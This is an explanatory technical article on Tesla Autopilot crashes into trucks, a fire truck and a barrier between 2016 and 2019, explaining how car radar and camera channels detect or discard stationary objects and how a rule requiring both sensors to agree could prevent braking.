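# Tesla Autopilot crashes into stationary and crossing objects, and what they show about joint camera and radar failure

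## The crashes, the cars and the case for using two sensors

Between 2016 and 2019, four Teslas running Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance suite, hit large obstacles on American highways. On May 7, 2016, a Model S struck a semitrailer crossing its path near Williston, Florida, killing the driver. On January 22, 2018, another Model S ran into a parked fire truck in Culver City, California, without injuring anyone. On March 23, 2018, a Model X in Mountain View, California, hit a crash attenuator, the crushable cushion in front of a concrete barrier, and the driver died. On March 1, 2019, a Model 3 hit a semitrailer crossing the highway in Delray Beach, Florida, killing the driver (Levin, 2019). Other Teslas on Autopilot struck parked emergency vehicles, and those crashes led the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicles, to open an investigation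 in 2021.

All four cars had a forward-facing camera and radar. Either sensor can in principle detect a truck or a barrier, and engineers fit both partly so that one will detect what the other misses. Yet neither produced a timely response. This could have happened in three ways. Something in the scene or the design may have caused both sensors to fail. The two may have failed at the same moment by coincidence. Or the failure of one may have been enough, because of how the software combined their data. A third kind of sensor might help in the first case, while in the last the obvious place to start is the software that combines the data.

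### What Autopilot did and what it left to the driver

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, examined all four crashes. *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), its report on Williston, uses "Autopilot" mainly for two functions running together. Traffic-Aware Cruise Control (TACC), an adaptive cruise control, holds a speed the driver chooses, slows to keep a set gap behind a slower vehicle, and returns to the chosen speed once it no longer detects a vehicle ahead. Autosteer detects the lane markings and steers the car within its lane. It works only when TACC is already on.

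If the sensors do not report an obstacle, TACC treats the road as open and holds the car's speed, or accelerates if the car had been following slower traffic.

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. TACC with Autosteer is Level 2, meaning the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises continuously. In its Mountain View report, the NTSB said the driver must monitor the automation, keep track of the traffic, understand the system's limits and be ready to take over at any time. Tesla checked on the driver indirectly, by measuring the slight turning force of a hand on the steering wheel. The NTSB considered this a poor measure because a driver can touch the wheel while looking elsewhere. It also cited research showing that people are bad at monitoring automation. If that is right, drivers were probably least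 reliable as a safeguard on long stretches where Autopilot had given them no recent reason to worry.

Two other functions ran alongside Autopilot. Forward collision warning (FCW) sounded a chime and showed a red car on the instrument panel when the software predicted a crash ahead. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) applied the brakes without the driver when a crash was imminent, mainly to make the impact less severe, though it sometimes prevented the crash. NHTSA described both functions in *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), the report that closed its investigation into the Williston crash. AEB worked whether or not Autopilot was active. Drivers could switch AEB off, but it came back on the next time the car started.

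The NTSB classed FCW and AEB as safety systems, and Traffic-Aware Cruise Control (TACC) and Autosteer as convenience systems. Tesla made a similar distinction, telling owners in its manual that TACC "is not a collision warning or avoidance system." The NTSB quoted the manual in its brief on the Culver City crash, *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2019).

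Tesla's Traffic-Aware Cruise Control (TACC) could slow the car at up to 0.5 g, half the acceleration of gravity. From 70 mph, stopping at that rate takes about 100 meters and a little over six seconds. TACC can therefore stop for a stationary truck only if the sensors detect it from farther away than that. Tesla added a separate alert for when the car was approaching another vehicle too fast for TACC to brake in time.

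So an obstacle in the lane should have triggered gentle braking by TACC, a warning from FCW and hard braking by AEB. But all three systems relied on the same camera and radar, so having three of them gave the car no extra way to detect an obstacle.

### What each sensor measures well and badly

The four cars did not all have the same equipment. The Culver City car had Tesla's first hardware version. According to the NTSB, Tesla introduced the second version, with different sensors and detection capabilities, on all new cars in October 2016. The Williston car, a 2015 model, came before that change. The other two came after it, including the Mountain View car, which had several cameras. Findings about the camera software in one generation may not apply to the next, but both generations had a camera looking forward through the windshield, a radar at the front, and short-range ultrasonic sensors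 around the body.

Each point in a camera image corresponds to a direction, so a camera is good at placing an object to the left or right, above or below. It also captures shape and color, which lets software tell a truck from a road sign, and it is the only one of the three sensors that can detect painted lane lines. A single camera cannot measure distance directly, so software has to estimate it, for example from how large a car appears. A car 1.8 meters wide fills about one degree of the view at 100 meters and two degrees at 50. To make this estimate, the software must already have recognized the object as a car and have a roughly correct figure for its width. Glare, darkness, fog, dirt and low contrast, such as a pale object against a bright sky, all degrade the image.

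A radar sends out radio waves and times the echo, which gives distance directly. It also measures the change in the echo's frequency, the Doppler shift, which gives the speed at which the car and the object are approaching each other. Both measurements work in the dark, and fog or rain affects them little. Radar is less accurate at measuring direction, and an error of two degrees displaces an object 100 meters away by about 3.5 meters, roughly the width of a lane. Car radars of this period measured height even less accurately, so an overhead sign and a stopped truck could be hard to tell apart. This is one reason their software commonly discarded stationary returns, the echoes from things that are not moving relative to the road.

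The ultrasonic sensors emit pulses of sound and time the echoes, and they have a range of a few meters. They help with parking, and Autosteer used them to shift the car away from a guardrail or a large vehicle alongside. They were no use against an obstacle ahead at highway speed, because a car at 70 mph covers five meters in about a sixth of a second.

### Why two sensors should be safer than one

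Engineers use the word "channel" for one sensor together with the software that turns its signal into a list of objects. A camera channel can therefore fail even when the camera captures a perfect image of a truck, because the software may not recognize the truck. Fusion combines the outputs of several channels into one picture of the road.

A channel can make two kinds of error. A miss is a failure to report a real obstacle in the car's path in time. A report half a second before impact is almost useless. The channel can also report a danger that is not there, which can lead to false braking, where the car brakes automatically when nothing in its path requires it. On a busy highway, false braking can cause a rear-end crash. Designers can usually reduce one error by accepting more of the other. NHTSA noted that the classification software in the Tesla, and in the Mercedes it tested for comparison,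 was designed to avoid false braking.

The usual case for fitting both a camera and a radar is that they work on different physical principles. Low sun can blind a camera but does not affect a radar. A radar may mistake a sign above the road for an obstacle on it, but a camera can see that the sign is overhead. Since the two have different weaknesses, the argument goes, they should not miss the same thing, so two mediocre sensors can make a very good system.

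The argument for two sensors can go wrong when a single cause can disable both, as an example with alarm clocks shows. Suppose a traveler sets two clocks, and each fails on one morning in a hundred. If the failures are independent, so that one clock's failure doesn't make the other's more likely, both fail on one morning in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. Now suppose that both clocks run off the wall socket and that half of each clock's failures come from power cuts. Each still fails on one morning in a hundred, so testing either clock alone would not reveal the difference. But a power cut stops both, so the traveler oversleeps on about one morning in 200, fifty times as often.

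A joint failure occurs when the camera and radar channels both miss the same obstacle in the same encounter, just as two alarm clocks might both fail to ring on the same morning. The failures are correlated if joint failures occur more often than the separate miss rates would predict if the channels were independent. A common cause is a single feature of the scene or the design that makes both channels fail, as a power cut does to the two clocks.

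A crash in which both sensors missed the obstacle shows that they failed together, but not that their failures are correlated, since independent sensors also sometimes fail at the same time. Showing correlation requires either failure rates from many encounters, including those that ended without a crash, or a mechanism that links the two failures. NHTSA found that Tesla's automatic emergency braking (AEB) braked only if the camera and radar both reported the object, so a miss by either sensor was enough to prevent braking.

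The argument from physics does have some evidence behind it. NHTSA cited an industry project, completed in 2011, that validated radar, camera and the fusion of the two as ways of avoiding or softening rear-end collisions. In the same project, however, no configuration responded reliably to vehicles crossing the car's path. One difficulty was that a crossing vehicle enters the field of view so late, and a shortage of time hurts any forward sensor, whatever its physics. (This cannot be the whole story at Williston, where NHTSA's reconstruction had the truck visible to the driver for at least seven seconds.)

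A second possible common cause is what the sensors were designed to do. NHTSA reported that Tesla's radar and camera subsystems were both designed for front-to-rear collisions, in which a car runs into the back of a vehicle ahead. Two sensors that work on different physical principles can still fail in the same situations if both were designed for the same kind of crash.

### Two agencies with different questions

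The NTSB determines the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes, but it cannot order anyone to make them. Its investigations do not assign fault, and federal law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages. NHTSA has more power but a narrower scope. It writes the federal safety standards, which do not cover many parts of a car, and it investigates possible defects and can seek a recall. Manufacturers test new technology themselves and decide when it is ready for sale, though NHTSA may set a standard later.

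NHTSA and the NTSB reached different conclusions about the Williston crash, though they agreed on the central technical fact, that the car's systems were not designed to respond to a truck crossing the road. NHTSA had asked a dozen manufacturers about their automatic emergency braking systems through model year 2016, and none claimed to have designed one that braked for crossing traffic. NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2017 without identifying a defect or any incident in which the systems had failed to perform as designed. It added that closing the case was not a finding that no defect existed.

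Eight months later, the NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on the automation. It also found that Autopilot's design contributed by letting the car driver disengage from driving for long periods. It recommended that manufacturers restrict such systems to the conditions for which they were designed. NHTSA had found no defect in part because the system was never meant to handle crossing traffic. The NTSB saw that limitation as a reason to keep the system off roads where traffic crosses.

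The disagreement sharpened after the Mountain View crash. In its report, the NTSB called NHTSA's approach to automated vehicles "misguided," saying the agency essentially waited for problems to occur. It asked NHTSA to evaluate whether Autopilot's limits, and the ease of misusing it, posed an unreasonable risk. The NTSB can only make recommendations, and NHTSA (2020) responded to them in a letter to the NTSB's chairman.

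Neither agency set out to measure whether cameras and radar tend to fail together, and their data were not well suited to it. Typical data that the Williston car stored, such as speed, steering angle and the distance to a vehicle ahead, describe what the combined system did or concluded. The NTSB had to rely on Tesla and its proprietary software to retrieve and interpret them. The camera images that investigators recovered came from an earlier, unrelated event, and no camera data were available for Culver City. Investigators could be much more certain that a car had not braked than about what each of its sensors had detected.

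## Why a car radar discards echoes from stationary objects

A car radar can detect a parked fire truck, because radio waves bounce off a stopped truck just as they do off a moving one. The German supplier Continental advertised one of its radars for its "capability to detect stationary objects without the help of a camera system," a line that appears in the *Installation Guide of Continental ARS-408-21 Radar* from Apollo, the self-driving project of the Chinese company Baidu. It is harder for the software to decide whether the echo comes from a truck in the lane or from one of the many harmless metal objects around a highway. Radars of the 2010s often could not distinguish the two at the distance where braking has to begin, so many designers wrote software that ignored most stationary objects.

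### From chirp to distance, speed and bearing

Tesla bought its radars from Bosch and Continental. The *Certification Conformity* page of the Model S manual lists the Bosch MRRevo14F and a Continental unit, and the Model 3 version lists the Continental ARS 4-B. The data sheets discussed below mostly describe other models from the same two suppliers. Those models work in the same band as Tesla's radars, around 77 GHz, with a wavelength of about 3.9 millimeters.

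The car's frequency-modulated continuous-wave (FMCW) radar transmits a chirp, a radio wave whose frequency rises at a steady rate, and repeats it thousands of times a second. By the time an echo returns, the radar is transmitting at a higher frequency. A circuit called a mixer combines the echo with the outgoing wave to produce a signal at the difference between their frequencies, called the beat frequency. Echoes from more distant objects take longer to return, so their beat frequency is higher.

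*Direction of Arrival Estimation with Virtual Antenna Array Using FMCW Radar* (2025) gives the beat frequency for an object at distance R as 2RB/(cT), where B is the span of frequencies the chirp covers, T is its duration and c is the speed of light. For example, if a chirp climbs 300 MHz in 20 microseconds (round numbers, not those of a particular radar), the echo from a truck 100 meters away returns after two-thirds of a microsecond. The transmitter has climbed 10 MHz by then, so the beat frequency is 10 MHz. Each further meter of distance adds 100 kHz to it.

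The car's own motion also shifts the echo's frequency. This Doppler shift is f = 2v/λ, where v is the closing speed and λ the wavelength. For a fixed object straight ahead of a car doing 33 meters per second (74 mph), the shift is 2 × 33 / 0.0039, or about 17 kHz. Within one chirp, it is easy to mistake for distance because it has the same effect as moving the object 17 centimeters.

The radar therefore compares each chirp's echo with the next. In 20 microseconds the car gets 0.66 millimeters closer to the truck, which shortens the round trip by 1.3 millimeters, a third of a wavelength. The echo's phase (its position in the wave's cycle) advances by a third of a turn in that time, or about 17,000 turns a second, which equals the Doppler shift. Bosch describes this method in the manual for one of its front radars. The radar derives distance from the beat frequency and speed from the phase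 differences between chirps.

Car radar is best at measuring speed. According to Continental's *ARS 408-21 Long Range Radar Sensor 77 GHz* (2020), the sensor can separate two objects whose speeds differ by 0.37 km/h, or about 0.1 meters per second. A radar like this could determine with little uncertainty whether the truck ahead was moving.

To find an object's bearing, the radar uses several receiving antennas side by side. An echo from straight ahead reaches them all at once, while an echo from the left reaches the leftmost antenna first, and the radar calculates the angle from the phase differences between antennas. Some radars also compare the echo's strength across several beams. Bosch's third-generation long-range radar used four fixed beams for this, according to Bosch's *LRR3* (2009). The width of the antenna array limits how finely the radar can separate objects by angle. For objects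 near straight ahead, *CARRADA Dataset* (2020) gives the smallest separation in radians as roughly the wavelength divided by that width.

Continental lists a beam 2.2 degrees wide for the long-range scan of its ARS 408-21 radar. At 100 meters the beam is about as wide as a lane, so two objects in neighboring lanes may merge into one echo unless their distance or speed differs. The radar can easily separate a moving car from a guardrail because their speeds differ by perhaps 30 meters per second, but a parked truck has the same speed as the guardrail, so the radar can't use speed, its best means of telling them apart.

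### From echoes to a target in the lane

The processor sorts the echoes into a grid by distance and closing speed. Most cells hold only noise, so the software picks out objects using constant false alarm rate (CFAR) detection, which adapts the detection threshold to the surrounding cells. *Radar-Inertial Odometry For Computationally Constrained Aerial Navigation* (2026) explains a common version, which averages the power in the cells around the one it is checking and reports a detection only if that cell exceeds the average by a set margin.

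The radar can miss stationary objects at this step. The car closes on all fixed objects ahead at nearly the same speed, so their echoes fall in a narrow strip of the grid. If a parked car stands among signposts and barriers, their echoes can raise the average around it, which raises the threshold that the parked car's echo must exceed.

One vehicle usually produces several detections, and the software groups those that seem to belong together. It then tracks each group by predicting where the object should be in the next measurement and matching new detections to that prediction. Scholtes and Eckstein (2021), two engineers at RWTH Aachen University, describe these steps in *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception*, a review of what makes car radars fail.

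Tracking suppresses noise, but it takes time. Continental's radar completes a measurement about every 72 milliseconds, during which a car at 33 meters per second travels 2.4 meters. If the software needed, for example, five matches in a row to accept an object, the car would travel about 12 meters in that time. The radar can also list only a limited number of objects, at most 32 for Bosch's 2009 model, and signs and guardrail posts that drivers don't need to brake for could take up many of those places on a highway.

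The software then picks the most relevant object, normally the nearest one in the car's predicted path. It predicts the path partly from how sharply the car is turning, and the prediction can be wrong. Scholtes and Eckstein list road curvature among the reasons a radar may pick the wrong vehicle as the one in front. A sign on the outside of a bend can also be directly ahead of the car for a second or two before the road curves away.

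The software calculates how fast each object is moving along the road by subtracting the object's closing speed from the car's own speed. If the car is traveling at 33 meters per second and closing on the car ahead at 5, the car ahead is moving at 28. A parked truck closes at 33, so the result is zero, as it is for an overhead sign, a bridge, a guardrail or a manhole cover. An object off to the side closes a little more slowly (32.5 meters per second for a post 10 degrees from straight ahead), so the software has to correct for the angle before it subtracts. In practice, small errors leave a value near zero. A semitrailer crossing at a right angle can be grouped with stationary objects, because almost none of its motion is toward or away from the radar.

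So the radar's most precise measurement does not help distinguish the truck from the sign. Echo strength is of limited help, because a flat metal plate facing the car can reflect as strongly as a much larger vehicle. The radar therefore has to tell them apart mainly by position, especially height.

### Telling a gantry from a truck

A sign gantry 5 meters above the radar is 1.4 degrees above the horizontal at 200 meters, 2.9 degrees at 100 meters, and 5.7 degrees at 50 meters. The car can easily pass under it, but at the distance where the software has to decide whether to brake, the gantry and a truck in the lane are only a few degrees apart in elevation.

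Many radars of the 2010s covered a range of vertical angles without measuring where in that range an echo came from. Bosch's 2009 data sheet lists a vertical field of view of 5 degrees and no height measurement. Aptiv (2020), another large supplier, also gives 5 degrees for its mid-range radar. *ARS4-A Short Range Radar* (2013), a data sheet from Continental's subsidiary A.D.C., gives a vertical field of 14 degrees for the far scan and 20 for the near one. It describes antennas in columns and gives no accuracy for vertical angles. Continental's data sheet for the ARS 408-21 lists the same two vertical fields and also gives no accuracy for height.

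A narrow beam helps a little, because the gantry passes out of the top of it as the car approaches. With a 5-degree beam aimed level, that happens about 115 meters before the gantry. But a car at 33 meters per second needs 111 meters to stop if it brakes at 0.5 g, the most that Tesla's Traffic-Aware Cruise Control could apply. If the object were a parked truck, the car would therefore have to start braking almost as soon as the gantry would have left the beam. With a 14-degree beam, the gantry stays in the beam until the car is 41 meters away. The radar may detect the gantry from even closer, because a beam has no sharp edge and a large steel structure just outside it can still return an echo.

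Height is hard to measure because car radars are small. The rule for horizontal separation also applies vertically, so a radar needs an antenna array about 78 millimeters tall to distinguish two objects 2.9 degrees apart vertically. The entire housing of Bosch's 2009 radar was 77 millimeters high. A shorter array can still estimate the height of a single object, but it has more trouble when a truck is stopped under a gantry, because the two echoes then have the same distance and speed.

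Bosch's fourth-generation long-range radar, which went into series production in 2014, added a beam that could estimate an object's height. Bosch said this helped to classify objects. In the same announcement, the company described a cheaper mid-range radar, on sale since mid-2013, but did not mention such a beam for it. Tesla's manual gives only the model name of the MRRevo14F, so it is unclear how well that unit could estimate height.

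Engineers also found a way to infer height without a taller antenna. Part of the signal travels straight between the radar and the object, and part bounces off the road. As the car approaches, the two parts alternately reinforce and cancel each other, so the echo grows stronger and weaker, and it does so faster for higher objects. With the radar half a meter above the road, the echo from a gantry 5.5 meters up goes through about one and a half cycles as the car moves from 100 to 90 meters away, while the echo from the back of a car, 1 meter up, goes through less than a third of a cycle.

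*FMCW Radar Height Estimation of Moving Vehicles by Analyzing Multipath Reflections* (2023) reports that Diewald and colleagues had used a feature of this kind to tell bridges from stationary vehicles. The paper's own measurements, made on a test field with a metal reflector at heights from 0 to 2.5 meters, suggest that the method can also estimate height. *Height estimation for automotive MIMO radar with group-sparse reconstruction* (2019) lists several other methods for deciding whether an object 50 to 200 meters away is overhead or in the car's path.

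The method was promising, but it works only after the car has moved much closer to the object. The car in this example would have to go from 100 meters away to about 72 before the echo completed one full cycle, which takes 0.85 seconds at 33 meters per second. By then it would be too late to stop at 0.5 g. The method also depends on how the road reflects the radar signal, and real roads are uneven. Scholtes and Eckstein note that slopes, dips and braking all change where the radar points relative to the road ahead. At 100 meters, a one-degree error changes an object's apparent height by 1.7 meters, enough to confuse a low sign with the top of a truck.

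### Why designers accepted the misses

Even a fairly good classifier would have produced mostly false alarms, because nearly all stationary echoes come from harmless objects. Suppose, for illustration, that a radar detects 10 stationary objects per kilometer that seem to lie in the car's lane, or a million over 100,000 kilometers of highway. Suppose 10 of these are real obstacles, such as stopped cars, and the rest are harmless objects such as signs and bridges. A classifier that recognizes 99 percent of real obstacles and wrongly accepts only 1 percent of harmless objects would then flag about 10 real obstacles and about 10,000 harmless objects.

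Over 100,000 kilometers, the car would brake for about 10 real obstacles and about 10,000 harmless objects. It would brake falsely once every 10 kilometers, or every five minutes at 33 meters per second, and only about one braking in a thousand would be for a real obstacle. For false brakings to be no more common than real ones, the classifier could mistake at most one harmless object in 100,000 for an obstacle. If the software instead ignored every stationary echo, it would miss 10 obstacles over the same distance, and the driver was supposed to be watching for those anyway.

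The same classifier works well on moving objects because almost everything moving at 25 meters per second in a highway lane is a vehicle. If 99 percent of moving echoes in the lane came from real vehicles, only about one in 10,000 of the classifier's reports would be wrong.

The invented numbers don't measure the problem on any real road, but false braking of this kind did happen. Scholtes and Eckstein cite a driving campaign in which comma.ai, a company that sells add-on driver assistance, looked for cases where automatic emergency braking activated and the human driver had not intervened. Overhead structures triggered two of the ten cases it found, which is too few to estimate a rate. They also cite a survey in which Tesla owners reported "phantom braking", some of it caused by overhead structures. Suzuki warned Vitara owners that toll gates, height-limit signboards, manhole covers and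 other metal objects could set off the car's radar-based system.

The industry project that NHTSA cited in its Williston report did not expect automatic braking for crossing vehicles, trees or poles soon, partly because such braking risked more false activations. The designers' reasoning was sound as long as the driver was ready to brake, which is harder to count on when the car also steers.

### Four ways to filter stationary objects

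Manufacturers did not all handle radar echoes from stationary objects in the same way, so the frequent claim in writing about these crashes that car radars "ignore stationary objects" is too general. Owners' manuals are the best public guide to the differences, though manufacturers have legal reasons to understate what their systems can do.

The crudest filter drops every stationary return. Volvo described something close to this in its S80 manual (chapter *Comfort and driving pleasure*), which says the radar "does not detect pedestrians, or oncoming, slow or stationary vehicles and objects." In the S60 manual (page *Radar sensor*), Volvo wrote only that the cruise control does not brake for slow or stationary vehicles. That wording could also describe a car whose radar detects a stopped vehicle but whose software does not respond to it. The owner could not tell which was happening.

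A second filter keeps a stationary object if the radar has previously tracked it moving. When the car in front brakes to a halt in a traffic jam, the software has tracked it as it slowed and can identify it as a vehicle. Bridges never move, so the filter removes them, and it rarely discards a stopped vehicle in ordinary traffic. It fails when the car approaches an obstacle that stopped before the radar could detect it. The worst case is a cut-out, where the vehicle ahead changes lanes and reveals a stopped one. *Stationary or Very Slow-Moving Objects*, a page of the manual for the 2008 Cadillac STS, warns that in this situation "your vehicle may accelerate toward objects".

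Another filter depends on speed. Volvo explained in *Changing target with Adaptive Cruise Control*, a page of the V90 manual, that below about 30 km/h the car slows for a stationary vehicle that comes into view when the one ahead moves away. Above that speed the system "will ignore the stationary vehicle and instead accelerate to the stored speed." Geometry may explain why the limit is so low. A car braking at 0.5 g from 30 km/h stops within about 7 meters. At that distance a gantry 5 meters above the radar is 35 degrees up, far outside the beam, so the software can wait until the gantry has left the beam before it brakes for a stationary object. At highway speed, any braking has to start while the gantry is still in the beam.

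The mildest approach keeps stationary objects but gives them lower confidence. Before braking, the software might require a longer track, a stronger echo or confirmation from a camera. This can work well when the extra evidence arrives, but if confirmation is late or missing, the driver sees the same result as if nothing had been detected. Volvo's V90 used a limited version of this approach, switching to standby below 5 km/h if the system could not determine whether an object was a stationary vehicle or something like a speed bump.

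Tesla probably used some form of the last approach, but the public evidence is incomplete. In a January 2017 report, NHTSA wrote that Tesla's radar was designed to detect targets moving in the same direction as the car. In a footnote, it added that the system was designed to avoid stationary objects in the car's path when cruise control was on. It also listed "In-Path Stationary Object" braking among the features Tesla had added through software updates. So by then, at least, Tesla did not discard every stationary return. NHTSA did not explain which returns the software kept or how much evidence it needed before braking.

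A radar that discards all echoes from stationary objects misses every parked fire truck, even if it misses very few vehicles in ordinary traffic. An average miss rate over all driving would hide this. A miss in one of these crashes also need not have been due to chance, since the same radar might have missed the same truck on every approach.

### What the cruise control standard requires

The international standard for adaptive cruise control allowed manufacturers to ignore stationary objects. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2018), better known as ISO 15622, sets minimum requirements, and its scope states that "The system is not required to react to stationary or slow moving objects." Systems that operate down to a standstill must attempt to stop behind "an already tracked vehicle", within their limited braking. This requirement is consistent with the filter that keeps only objects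 the radar has already detected moving.

ISO defines an object as "slow" if its speed along the centerline of the car with the system is less than the greater of 1 meter per second and 10 percent of the car's speed. For a car doing 33 meters per second, the limit is 3.3 meters per second, or about 7 mph. A truck crossing at a right angle therefore counts as slow however fast it is going.

The standard covers cruise control rather than automatic emergency braking, and it is a minimum, so manufacturers can still build systems that brake for parked trucks. A driver could reasonably expect a car that steers itself and keeps its distance to stop for a fire truck, but a system could meet this part of the standard without doing so. ISO's draft of a fourth edition keeps the exemption's wording unchanged.

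### What newer radars measure, and what remains hard

The main advance since then is the imaging radar, also called 4D radar, which measures vertical angle along with distance, speed and horizontal angle. Continental's *From Convenience to Increased Safety* (2019) presents the ARS540 as the company's first long-range radar with precise vertical resolution. The product page, *Advanced Radar Sensor ARS540*, gives a range of 300 meters and an angular accuracy of 0.1 degrees horizontally and vertically. At 100 meters that is an error of about 17 centimeters, small enough to distinguish the height of a gantry from that of a truck.

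Continental said in *Fifth Radar Generation Meets Future Requirements for Automated Driving* that its new radars could detect the tail of a traffic jam under a bridge. Older radars had the least information to work with in this case, because the bridge and the last car are at the same distance and have the same ground speed. Bosch claims in *Front radar premium* that its own imaging radar measures height directly, with a vertical field of 24 degrees and a range of up to 302 meters. In *Operating principle of the front and corner radar*, it also claims that its latest generation reliably detects small objects and uses deep learning to interpret the echoes. These are the suppliers' own claims, and none includes a rate of missed obstacles or false braking on real roads.

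A radar that can place one isolated object to within 0.1 degrees can still merge two objects that are much farther apart than that, because angular accuracy is not the same as resolution. *On the Characterization and Limits of 4D Radar for Aided Inertial Navigation* (2026) explains that the antenna layout still sets the limits on angle, while the chirp sets those on distance and speed. Even with imaging radar, a parked truck is harder to separate from a barrier than a moving truck is, because the parked truck and the barrier both have a ground speed of zero.

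If the road's slope changes by 1 percent, the surface 100 meters ahead is a meter higher or lower than the software would calculate, an error about six times the radar's own. Signals can also bounce off a guardrail before they reach the sensor and make the radar detect objects that are not there, which Scholtes and Eckstein list as a cause of unnecessary braking. They expect interference between radars to become a bigger problem as more cars carry radar. Interference rarely creates a false object, but it can make a radar less sensitive to real ones.

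If the software knows an object's height, it can rule out bridges and gantries, which cause a large share of the false alarms. Height doesn't help it distinguish a car parked on the shoulder of a bend from one stopped in the lane, because both have the same height, size and speed. To tell them apart, the software has to know where the lane goes, which usually requires a camera or a map.

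## How the camera classified obstacles, and why both sensors had to agree

The radars of the 2010s could not distinguish a parked truck from an overhead sign on their own. Teslas of model years 2014 to 2016 therefore also used a camera, whose software recognized vehicles mainly from behind. The car made an emergency stop only if both the radar and the camera detected the object, so it would not make one for an object the camera missed, even if the radar detected it.

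The camera channel ran on the EyeQ3, an image-processing chip from the Israeli supplier Mobileye. Tesla wrote its own software around the chip, and outsiders never learned exactly how the work was divided. Mobileye's chief executive, Ziv Aviram, said only that Tesla built its own system on top of Mobileye's technology, according to the electric-car news site Electrek. A description of the EyeQ3 therefore can't fully explain what the car did with the chip's output. It also applies only to the Williston and Culver City cars, since the other two had Tesla's later hardware.

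### From image to target

NHTSA described only the classification step of the EyeQ3's processing. The other steps described below are general to single-camera systems of that generation.

The software first searches each image for candidate regions, patches that might contain a vehicle. A typical clue is a dark shadow on the road with horizontal edges above it and a vertical edge on each side. The software discards most of the image at this stage because examining every patch closely would take too much computing.

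A classifier then scores each candidate against patterns learned from labeled pictures. If the score for "car" or "truck" stays above a threshold for several images in a row, the object becomes a target. According to NHTSA, the EyeQ3 relied on a large set of images of the rears of vehicles, and complex or unusual shapes could delay or prevent classification.

Finally, the software estimates the distance. VSI Labs (2019), a research firm, lists several methods that Mobileye has used, one of which uses the vehicle's position on the road. If the camera is at height h and the bottom of the vehicle appears at an angle a below the horizon, the distance is h / tan(a). For a camera 1.4 meters up, the bottom of a car 100 meters away appears 0.8 degrees below the horizon. If the measured angle is off by a tenth of a degree, the estimate could be as low as 89 meters or as high as 114 meters.

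The back of a car has all the features this process uses. It is compact and roughly rectangular, with a lamp on each side and tires that touch the road at the bottom corners. The side of a semitrailer is a long blank panel that can stretch across several lanes, with open space underneath. NHTSA wrote that the side of a trailer would not be a "true" target in the EyeQ3's dataset. A fire truck parked at an angle shows part of its side and part of its back, so its outline and lamp spacing match neither view well. A crash attenuator isn't a vehicle, and a classifier with labels only for vehicles and pedestrians can't label it correctly.

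A trailer can also cause an error in the distance estimate. If its lower edge is 1.1 meters above the road, a camera 1.4 meters high and 100 meters away records that edge less than 0.2 degrees below the horizon. Software that mistook the edge for the place where the vehicle meets the road would put the trailer 467 meters away. The software could get the right distance from the wheels, but only if it recognized them as part of the same object. Nothing public shows that this error occurred in any of the crashes, but the example shows how much the distance estimate depends on the software knowing which way the vehicle is facing.

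### Not seen, not classified, or classified too late

A camera channel can miss a truck because glare or low contrast hides it. Better software can recover little from such an image, but a camera that captures a wider range of brightness might help.

Probably more often, anyone looking at the picture can see the truck, but it fits none of the software's classes. The software may have found the candidate and rejected it, or kept it as an unknown object. More training pictures of trailer sides would help in this case, and so would a method that doesn't need a class.

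The classification can also arrive too late. From 74 mph, Traffic-Aware Cruise Control needs about 111 meters to stop the car, while a hard emergency stop at 0.9 g on a dry road takes about 62. If the classifier identifies the truck as an obstacle at 80 meters, only the emergency system can still prevent the crash. At 40 meters, even braking at 0.9 g would leave the car hitting the truck at about 44 mph. The classifier may well be this late with an unusual shape, because the score often rises only as the object grows in the image.

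A camera that misses an obstacle needs a different remedy from a classifier that rejects one, but the two failures can look the same in a log that records only targets and braking. The NTSB found no record that the Williston car had identified the truck as either a moving hazard or a stationary object. Without the images, that finding doesn't show whether the camera missed the truck or the classifier rejected it.

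### What Mobileye and Tesla said the system was for

On July 1, 2016, the day after news of the Williston crash became public, Mobileye defined automatic emergency braking (AEB) as a technology for avoiding rear-end collisions. The crash involved a vehicle crossing from the side, which Mobileye said "current-generation AEB systems are not designed to actuate upon." The company promised that, starting in 2018, its systems would detect vehicles turning across the car's path.

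ITPro's *Tesla Autopilot supplier Mobileye cuts ties with electric car maker* reports that Tesla replied the same day. Tesla said that Autopilot had, since January 2016, braked for "any interruption of the ground plane" in the car's path that matched a consistent radar signature. The ground plane is the software's model of the road surface, and an interruption is anything that appears to stand on it. Electrek's *Tesla elaborates on Autopilot’s automatic emergency braking capacity over Mobileye’s system* interpreted this to mean that Tesla's own software could respond to obstacles that Mobileye's could not recognize.

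The two statements are compatible, because Mobileye described the situations for which it had built its classifier, while Tesla described an additional test that did not require classifying the obstacle. But Tesla claimed less in its answers to NHTSA. It wrote that its warning and braking system was designed to detect slow, slowing and stopped vehicles "moving in the same general direction" as the car, and that it had validated emergency braking for front-to-rear collisions. The press statement should therefore not be read as a promise that the car would stop for the side of a trailer.

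Tesla and Mobileye were ending their partnership, so each had a reason to describe the system's limits in a way that suited it. In September, Mobileye's chairman, Amnon Shashua, told Reuters that Tesla had been "pushing the envelope in terms of safety", in an interview carried by Fortune's *Mobileye Says It and Tesla Are Never Ever Getting Back Together* (2016). Tesla maintained that they split because it planned to develop its own vision system. The dispute doesn't affect the main technical point, because NHTSA, Mobileye and Tesla's own answers all describe a system built for rear-end collisions.

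### The rule that both sensors must agree

NHTSA wrote, "The system requires agreement from both sensor systems to initiate automatic braking." The NTSB described a narrower case. With Traffic-Aware Cruise Control on, the emergency braking could respond to an object in the car's path that the camera could not classify as a vehicle, but only if both the camera and the radar detected it.

So the system could still have braked for a trailer it had not classified, provided both the camera and the radar detected something in the car's path.

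The NTSB's wording leaves open whether a recognized vehicle also needed confirmation from the radar, but NHTSA's covers every case. Written as logic, the rule is:

brake = (camera reports the object) AND (radar reports the object)

The table compares it with a rule that accepts a report from either sensor, for a real obstacle in the lane.

| Camera | Radar | Both must agree | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
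| reports it | reports it | brakes | brakes |
| reports it | misses it | does not brake | brakes |
| misses it | reports it | does not brake | brakes |
| misses it | misses it | does not brake | does not brake |

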